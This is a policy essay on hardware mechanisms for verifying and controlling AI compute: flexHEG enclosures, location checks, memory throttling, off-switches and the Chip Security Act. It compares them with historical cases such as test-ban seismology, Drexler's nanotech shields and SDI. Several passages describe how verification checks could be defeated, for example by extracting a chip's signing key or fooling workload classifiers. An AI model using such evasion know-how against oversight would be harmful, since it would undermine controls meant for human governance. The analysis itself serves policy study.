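In November 2024, flexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders concerned with catastrophic risk, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Developers demonstrated an early prototype the same month. But according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, no flexHEG projects were active by early 2026 and progress seemed to have stalled. The paper attributes this to high costs, little prospect of revenue and weak incentives to adopt the device.

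The stall is not evidence that the technology failed, because the projects had received less than $5 million and Petrie and Aarne's plan calls for between $10 million and $100 million. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe also left open the difficult question of whether an enclosure can keep out a state. It measured a chip's power use in fine detail, which is useful for checking what the chip is doing.

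Work on related hardware has continued. According to the same essay, the start-up Tamper Sec is developing physical protection for existing servers, and another, Earendil, is working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative. Ansari judged that counting operations on the chip, including with flexHEGs, still needed research and development, and found that the mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty were also the least mature.

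### What regulators could use today

Some simpler checks already work. To bill customers, cloud companies record how many chips each one uses and for how long. Researchers have also trained classifiers that distinguish AI training from other work by its power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy on ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested how well these classifiers work when a customer is trying to fool them.

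Confidential computing can go further by signing a record of the software a chip has loaded. Petrie and Aarne reported in 2025 that Nvidia's version worked only within a single server, and that the company did not claim it would resist sophisticated physical attacks. An owner could also run other software without asking for a signature. These limits matter less within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a large effort to defeat the checks.

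Location checks are the closest to wide use. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip, the distance to the chip is at most

d = c × t / 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, so if the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed one up. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of such checks on Nvidia's H100s. The checks would fail if a smuggler could extract the chip's signing key and put it on a computer in Singapore, so even this simple measure needs some protection against tampering.

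Other researchers are studying hardware that no chip has yet. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) proposes controls that would slow an AI down by restricting its use of a chip's memory. Ma, Forzani and their colleagues at Princeton tested the controls on a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100. Cutting the capacity of a shared memory store to an eighth slowed the main calculations for reading a prompt by 80 per cent, but hardly affected those for writing the answer. Making the same store respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the calculations for writing the answer instead. Most of the ordinary graphics and scientific programs they tried slowed down much less, and the controls needed very little extra circuitry.

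This is better evidence than anyone could get for a quantum tripwire, because engineers know how an A100 works and can simulate it closely. But the study leaves the main safety questions open. An AI running at a fifth of its normal speed can do in five hours the harm it would otherwise do in one, so throttling mainly gives people more time to respond. Something also has to trigger the slowdown. Ma and Forzani suggest either a detector on the chip, which would require researchers to understand AI models better, or a signal from a trusted authority. They assume that no attacker can alter the chip itself, and flexHEG's designers are trying to prevent that kind of tampering.

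### Who would want it

AI companies have a commercial reason to buy tamper-resistant hardware, since a thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model. But *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* points out that chipmakers would probably have invested more in such hardware by now if demand were strong. It gives a 50 per cent chance that AI hardware that fully prevents or fully reveals tampering will be on sale before 2030, and only about 15 per cent if governments do not push for it. These are intuitive guesses, but they fit the funding record.

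Exporters could have a stronger motive. CNAS suggests that the US government promise chipmakers better access to foreign markets if they add certain security features, which would pay for the research without public money. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* similarly argues that verification would let companies sell chips and AI more widely while protecting their intellectual property. Helping companies gain customers is probably the device's best chance of adoption before a crisis.

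For rival states, the value of verification depends on how much they could gain by cheating. In a simple model, Petrie and colleagues find that an agreement is likely to hold if early detection keeps a cheat's chance of winning the AI race to 75 per cent or less. The states must also see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from uncoordinated development, and value victory at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. For a state at all three limits, cheating would be worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping the agreement. If faster detection cut its chance of winning to 50 per cent, cheating would be worth only about 0.68. On these assumptions, better verification can make an agreement much more stable, but only between states that already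 take the danger seriously.

Chipmakers object most strongly to kill switches. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that building them into chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He cited the 1993 Clipper chip, which was meant to give the US government access to encrypted phone calls. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Foreign buyers have similar fears. A few days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

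Cost and space are lesser obstacles. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through a chip, each of which would disable essential operations unless it received up-to-date authorization. Ansari reports that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. A buyer would still have to accept that someone else could stop the chip from working.

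The objection applies to some versions of flexHEG as well. Nobody could trigger the tamper response remotely, but if a device has to receive an update every three months, whoever signs the updates can shut it down by withholding them. Requiring several states to agree on new rules would make the rules harder to abuse but would not reassure a country outside the group. A device that only verifies claims gives nobody the power to shut it down. It also protects trade secrets better than an inspector with full access would, because it can confirm that a model stayed under a limit without revealing anything else. Governments could still force owners to use it, so the privacy it offers depends partly on the law.

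### What Congress is about to require

The US Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require much less than a flexHEG. Exporters of advanced chips would have to use some method to check whether their chips had been diverted to a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

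The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster has an interest in the bill. Still, in December 2025 Nvidia had announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

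Critics also argue that tracking would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could expose the systems that depend on the chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that chips already transmit data on temperature and power use, and that location software would add little. It also complains that trade associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence that the technology won't work. This complaint is fair, but regulators could answer both sides by starting with a limited group of exporters and paying hackers to look for flaws, much as CNAS recommended in 2024.

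The bill is now close to becoming law. Nvidia and AMD lobbied in September to remove or soften the chip provisions in the annual defence bill (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). But the text that negotiators released on 8 December includes the Chip Security Act and two related bills (Techkoll, 2026, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*). One related bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Both houses still have to vote, and Bloomberg expects them to pass the new controls within days.

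Even so, the law may do little to encourage hardware that has not been built. The March committee version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require methods that are already "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. The department could choose location signals or settle for periodic audits. Rehman objects that a smuggler could prepare for a scheduled audit, and says inspections should be random or on very short notice. If the final version keeps this wording, exporters will have a reason to buy location software but not to pay for an enclosure that does not exist yet.

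The act could still help flexHEGs indirectly. Once location checks can cost smugglers money, smugglers will attack them, and regulators will learn which protections fail. That experience would create demand for stronger hardware. But Congress also has cheaper options, such as a whistleblower programme against chip smuggling, which needs no new device. The Senate unanimously passed a bill to create one in May, as NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reported.

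### The seismologists who prepared for a test ban

Experts have prepared to verify a treaty long before states were ready to sign it. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to plan a worldwide system for detecting underground nuclear tests. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War. The conference did not begin negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until 1994.

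In the meantime the experts tested their plans in stages. In a trial in 1984, stations around the world exchanged brief summaries of their measurements. By the next large trial, in 1991, they could exchange full digital recordings. A third trial began in 1995 with a prototype data centre near Washington, and the treaty's monitoring network drew heavily on it. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996, less than three years after negotiations began. The network now has more than 300 stations, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

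The experts had a working design when a treaty became politically possible, and they had revised it as communications improved. But the political will owed much more to the end of the Cold War than to their work. Even with a working design, the treaty is still not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

They also had an easier technical problem. Seismometers already existed in 1976, and an underground explosion shakes the ground far beyond the testing country's borders. A training run leaves much weaker traces outside the data centre, mainly its power use and heat, so inspectors need either access to the building or a device they can trust inside it. The precedent therefore supports improving location checks, seals and inspections more than it supports expecting an enclosure that can resist tampering by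 a state to be ready in time.

The seismologists' cooperation across the political divide would be the easiest part of their method to copy. American and Chinese engineers could seal a few ordinary AI servers, watch them with cameras and try to cheat each other's checks. They could start without a new chip, and they would soon learn which inspections each government would accept.

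## What early work leaves behind when the hardware does not arrive

The seismologists could test their network because its instruments already existed. In the 1980s two other groups planned defences around hardware that never arrived. One wanted to protect the world from microscopic machines that could copy themselves, and its work took little more than some of its members' time. The other wanted to stop nuclear missiles in flight and spent about $30 billion.

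### An immune system for the planet

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler predicted that engineers would learn to make assemblers, tiny machines that build things by putting molecules in place. Some would be replicators, which could copy themselves. If a replicator that could live on ordinary materials escaped, or if someone released it on purpose, it might multiply and destroy living things on a huge scale. People came to call this danger "grey goo".

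Drexler thought careful designers could prevent accidents. They could give each replicator a counter that stopped it after a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. The public could have limited assemblers, which would make only the products programmed into them. Scientists who needed more freedom could use a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, with a work space no wider than a human hair. Sensors, a diamond shell and a layer of incendiary metal would surround the work space, and any attempt to break in would burn everything inside. A flexHEG enclosure would work in much the same way, but would wipe a secret key instead of burning its contents.

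None of this would stop somebody else from eventually building a dangerous replicator. To defend against one, Drexler proposed "active shields", nanomachines that would fight hostile replicators of every kind. But he saw that only assemblers could make a shield, and that a dangerous replicator would be far easier to design, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The threat would therefore become possible before the defence, however early people started designing shields. Drexler hoped that whoever built the first assemblers would keep them contained and use the lead to develop shields.

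Drexler also planned for engineers, hobbyists and automated design programs to invent replicators and shields and test them against one another inside sealed laboratories. The most promising shields would then go on to trials in Earthlike environments in space. But all of these tests need an assembler. Drexler admitted that "we cannot yet describe either threats or shields with any accuracy", and his evidence that shields could work was an analogy with immune systems, police forces and armies, which often succeed. The analogy makes it plausible that some defence is possible, but it is weak evidence that people would have one in time, because the immune systems we can study all belong to species that survived.

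### Rules for an industry that did not exist

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, turned the built-in safeguards into guidelines. Twelve people, including Drexler, met for three days in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and by June 2000 the institute had published version 3.7 of the guidelines for comment. The central rule was that no replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. Under the guidelines, designers should make devices depend on artificial nutrients or transmitted instructions, set dates after which the devices would stop working, and encrypt each device's blueprint so that a single copying error would turn it into nonsense. Insurers could offer discounts to companies that complied.

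The institute modeled its nanotechnology guidelines on the recombinant DNA guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health issued in the 1970s, which private laboratories followed voluntarily. But those biologists already had experiments they wanted to run, and they could test a safeguard. In 1976 Roy Curtiss announced a strain of *E. coli* that could not survive without nutrients missing from the human gut, the same idea as Drexler's vitamin safeguard, ten years before his book. In 2000 nobody had a replicator, so there was no work to which the nanotechnology guidelines could apply.

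*Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, argued that useful manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) described the alternative, a factory of fixed, specialised tools. The smallest tools make tiny parts, and progressively larger ones join these into bigger parts, up to products of any size. A tool taken out of the factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". Such a factory could produce goods cheaply and in large quantities without containing any machine able to survive and multiply outdoors.

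This dealt with accidents better than any safeguard in the guidelines. Someone could still build a replicator on purpose. Jacobstein kept the idea of an "immune system" in his draft for that case, but conceded that a skilled attacker might turn it against itself, as in autoimmune disease. Like the flexHEG designers' move from enforcement to verification, the 2004 argument changed what engineers should build first, and working it out required no new hardware. But the flexHEG designers made their change in less than a year, while this one came 18 years after the book. By then the fear of grey goo had spread well beyond Drexler's readers, and it continued after the assumption behind it had been dropped.

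Nobody has built a sealed assembler laboratory, an active shield or an assembler of the kind Drexler described. In 2006 Jacobstein thought the factories might take more than a decade to develop. By the time Drexler spoke to Open Philanthropy (2015), the word "nanotechnology" often referred to largely unrelated work on materials and small devices.

Few people outside the circle that wrote the safeguards used them. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle supported the guidelines, but Freitas had reviewed them and Merkle had helped revise them. Reynolds, who gave them a section in a law-review article on nanotechnology policy, had attended the Monterey workshop. Biologists still make organisms that depend on artificial nutrients, but they already had that idea. The work leaves behind a set of design rules that someone could use if assemblers are ever built, and the 2004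 argument, which would probably be more useful.

### Beams that were far too weak

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that critics soon nicknamed "Star Wars". The missiles already existed, unlike Drexler's replicators, but scientists still had to develop the defence against them.

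The plan was to attack in layers, first while the missiles were climbing, then while their warheads coasted through space among decoys, and finally as the warheads fell towards their targets. Planners considered lasers in orbit, lasers on the ground directed by mirrors in space, beams of hydrogen atoms, X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions, and interceptors that would destroy a missile or warhead by hitting it.

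In November 1983 the council of the American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, authorised a study of the beam weapons. According to Physics Today, it hoped for a public report by the autumn of 1985, but the report came out in April 1987. Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, compared the best results so far with what a national defence would need:

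| Weapon | Best result by 1987 | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser using hydrogen or deuterium fluoride | More than 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times the power |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times the power |
| Excimer laser, which fires pulses of ultraviolet light | About 10,000 joules a pulse | At least 10,000 times the energy |
| Free-electron laser, at the wavelength required | Peaks of about 1 megawatt | 100,000 to 1 million times the peak power |
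| Beam of hydrogen atoms | Existing particle accelerators | 100 times the voltage and the share of time the beam is on |

The physicists thought nobody had enough information to say whether the weapons were possible, and estimated that it would take "a decade or more" of intensive research just to make an informed decision. They also warned that adding decoys, redesigning missiles or attacking the satellites might be easier and cheaper for an enemy than building the beams would be for the United States.

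Supporters of SDI objected to the timetable. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, wrote a 70-page reply and debated the study's two chairmen in *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987). The Heritage Foundation complained in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* that the group had not substantiated its estimate. The complaint was reasonable, because nobody has a formula for converting a factor of 10,000 into years.

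The estimate still held up well. By 1993 SDI's managers had spent nine years and $4.9 billion on beams. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that progress had been slower than expected. The managers wanted another $777 million over four years before even deciding whether to fund full demonstrations of several weapons. That decision would have come in about 1997, ten years after the physicists' report. A shortage of money may explain part of the delay, since GAO calculated that beam research had received about $800 million less in nine years than the 1984 plan had called for in six.

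### Software that nobody could test

More research might have made the lasers strong enough, but David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, raised a problem that research could not fix. He resigned from an SDI advisory panel in June 1985 and published his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He pointed out that the software would have to track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons and check for hits, using a network of computers that the enemy was trying to destroy. Programmers would have to write it without knowing what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like, and the enemy could change them on the day of an attack.

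Large programs become reliable when people run them in realistic conditions and correct what goes wrong. SDI's software would face realistic conditions for the first time in a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the system beforehand, even if it would in fact work.

He did not think mathematical proof could replace the missing test. The proved programs he had seen were all well under 500 lines long, and nobody could write a specification for SDI's software and be sure it was right. Programmers have since proved longer programs, such as the seL4 kernel, which has thousands of lines. They still have trouble with specifications, as Dickson and other critics of provably safe AI said in 2024.

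The panel that Parnas had left disagreed with him. In its December 1985 report, it judged the software feasible if designers chose a loosely coordinated system whose parts could work and be tested separately. That design would have left fewer connections untested, but it could not have provided a realistic enemy to test against. GAO's *Strategic Defense System* (1990) warned that the programme would still not have tested the first phase of the defence as a whole by 1993, and so could not support the scheduled decisions on developing or deploying any of it.

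Drexler also suggested that a missile defence like SDI could itself be an active shield if it fired automatically at any massed launch, whichever side was attacking, and took no daily orders from generals. He thought such a system would threaten nobody, and that building it would give people practice for the shields they would need later. If Parnas was right, it would have been the hardest kind of defence to trust, because no human could overrule it when it made a mistake.

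### What the money bought

The White House asked for $39.7 billion for the fiscal years 1985 to 1993, and Congress appropriated $29.5 billion, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*. GAO (1993) puts the full cost at more than $30 billion. When Les Aspin, the defence secretary, declared the "Star Wars era" over in May 1993, no part of the shield Reagan had described was in service. Aspin renamed the organisation and gave priority to defending troops and allies against shorter-range missiles.

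Two former directors of the programme, Henry Cooper and James Abrahamson, argued that year that the investment had been worthwhile, in an article reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023). They were defending their own work, but SDI did pay for much of the early research on interceptors that destroy warheads by collision, which American missile defences now rely on. Science Spot's *New Study*, which reposts a later announcement from the American Physical Society, credits the physicists' 1987 report with helping to move money from beams to interceptors.

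A funder should still ask how much of this would have happened without SDI. The US Army first flight-tested such an interceptor in February 1983, a month before Reagan's speech, and hit a dummy warhead with one in June 1984, so SDI probably sped up work that had already begun. Interceptors also received only $4.8 billion, or 23 per cent, of the $20.9 billion that GAO counted up to 1991, so they could have been developed for much less without the rest of the programme.

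Colleagues told Parnas they knew the SDI software could not be built, but wanted the programme to continue because it might fund good research. He answered that good research would be useful far beyond SDI, and that scientists and engineers could manage it better in a separate programme. He also asked whether it was honest to take money that the public had provided in the hope of a missile shield.

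The effect on arms control is harder to judge. Reagan had hoped that a defence would make it possible to eliminate the missiles. He and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very deep cuts in Reykjavik in October 1986, but the talks collapsed when Reagan refused Gorbachev's demand that SDI stay in the laboratory for ten years. Critics thought Reagan had given up a historic agreement for a shield that nobody knew how to build. They also objected to his administration's attempt to reinterpret the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* lists that attempt among the reasons Congress was losing patience with the programme.

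Supporters reply that the Soviet Union negotiated because it feared SDI. The order of events fits neither account well. In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed one that December. SDI therefore did not block arms control for long. But if SDI had been the main pressure on Gorbachev, it is odd that he dropped this demand without getting any limit on the programme.

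### A search for people who acted early

Two famous cases don't show how often early work fails. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for more in its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020). It searched for people who had tackled a severe new threat at least a decade ahead, with little feedback and little support from other scientists. Many people who work on AI risk believe they are in that position.

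One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. Each lead's overall score was a weighted average:

| Criterion | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Years between the action and the threat | 20 | 45% |
| Lack of feedback while developing a solution | 10 | 23% |
| Complexity of the prediction required | 5 | 11% |
| Novelty of the threat | 3 | 7% |
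| Severity of the threat | 2 | 5% |
| Lack of concern among other scientists | 2 | 5% |
| How specific the solution was to the threat | 2 | 5% |

For comparison, Korzekwa also scored the physicist Leó Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret in 1936. Szilárd scored 7.24, higher than any of the leads. The next highest scores were 7.11 for Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance and 6.80 for Open Quantum Safe, a project to develop post-quantum cryptography. The average was about 5.6. Korzekwa could not find enough information to score a 2006 conference on post-quantum cryptography. AI Impacts found no clear example of what it was looking for, but thought six of the leads might qualify on further investigation.

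Feedback was more plentiful than expected. The leads averaged only 3.8 out of 10 on lack of feedback, and none scored above 7. People preparing New Orleans for a storm like Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes. The Swiss, who fortified the Alps against invasion, could watch other countries' wars to see which weapons and tactics worked.

AI Impacts offers two readings of this. Feedback may be common across many situations, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect it too. Or AI may be a rare exception, because the first serious failure to control a very powerful system could leave no chance to try again. The survey does not show which reading is correct. The answer may also differ within a single project, since SDI's engineers got plenty of feedback on each laser but none on how the whole defence would perform in a war.

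### Why the survey gives no success rate

The survey's scores measure how closely a case resembles work on AI risk and leave out whether it succeeded, so they are not evidence that early action rarely works. A companion page, AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, lists three questions to ask about each case: how well it fits, whether the effort succeeded and, if it failed, why. So far the page addresses only the first.

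Even whether Szilárd's case fits is a matter of judgement. The companion page's criterion is action at least 15 years ahead, but the first atomic bombs came 11 years after his patent, so he qualifies only if he expected them to take longer. An earlier search, MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013), had listed the patent among the cases that seemed unlikely to be informative. The 20 leads do not include Drexler's shields or SDI.

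The scores are rough. On average, Korzekwa's high estimate for a case was 80 per cent above the low one, and more than half the cases had a high estimate above Szilárd's 7.24. The scores also depend heavily on the weights. A threat ten years away scored 7.1 for lead time and one twenty years away scored 9.6, a difference that adds 1.1 points to the overall score. That is about the gap between Szilárd's score and the 6.12 for the effort to save the Cavendish banana from a fungus.

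A success rate calculated from AI Impacts' cases would be unreliable even if every case were scored perfectly, because of how the cases were found. AI Impacts searched the internet, asked friends and colleagues, and offered a bounty for good leads, so it found efforts that people remember. Suppose there have been 100 early efforts and 10 succeeded. If searchers hear about 8 of the successes and 9 of the failures, the success rate will look like 47 per cent instead of 10. The bias could also run the other way, because people may forget a danger that somebody quietly prevented. If searchers hear about 2 of the successes and 45 of the failures, the rate will look like 4 per cent, and nobody knows which example is closer to the truth.

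### Cheap failures and costly ones

The survey offers little evidence of how often early work fails, but far more was lost when SDI failed than when the nanotechnology guidelines did. The Monterey workshop took up 36 days of people's time, and the revisions perhaps a few years more. SDI's budget would have paid for thousands of paper studies. If all 17 members of the physicists' group had worked full time for 18 months at $200,000 a year each, surely an overestimate, their study would have cost about $5 million, roughly a thousandth of what SDI spent on beams. The group told Congress in 1987 that the beams were not close to ready, which was still true $4.9 billion into the programme. The study relied on earlier laser experiments, so paper alone would not have been enough, but much of that research was older than SDI.

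How easily people can stop the work also matters. Jacobstein could rewrite the guidelines in 2006 without closing a laboratory or cancelling a contract. SDI had contractors, staff and a president's support, and Parnas complained that every member of his panel stood to profit if it continued. GAO found in 1991 that SDI managers had often started projects on unrealistic budgets and schedules, then cancelled or cut back major demonstrations.

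Congress limited the spending by approving the money a year at a time. It gave the programme about a quarter less than the White House requested and never paid to deploy the first phase of the defence, which would have cost between $69.6 billion and $87 billion. The failure could therefore have been several times more expensive. Spending continued after the 1993 announcement. Annual funding for missile defence fell from $3.8 billion to $2.8 billion but was back at $3.8 billion by 1998, with different priorities.

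The worst losses come when a government depends on a safeguard that never arrives. The United States mostly avoided this by keeping its nuclear weapons as a deterrent. CSIS's *MDA and the Color of Money* points out that the 1972 treaty also helped keep national missile defence at the research stage. The exception was Reykjavik, where Reagan treated an unproven shield as too valuable to restrict.

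Drexler wanted governments to rely on his shields much more heavily. He called attempts to block research on nanotechnology and AI "deadly pseudo-solutions" and proposed working towards active shields instead. A government that took this advice would have let the danger develop while counting on a defence that nobody could yet describe. The failure of the shields did little harm, partly because no government took the advice and partly because the replicators never came. Google and Cloudflare did not need such luck when they tried SIKE, because they had paired it with an established code.
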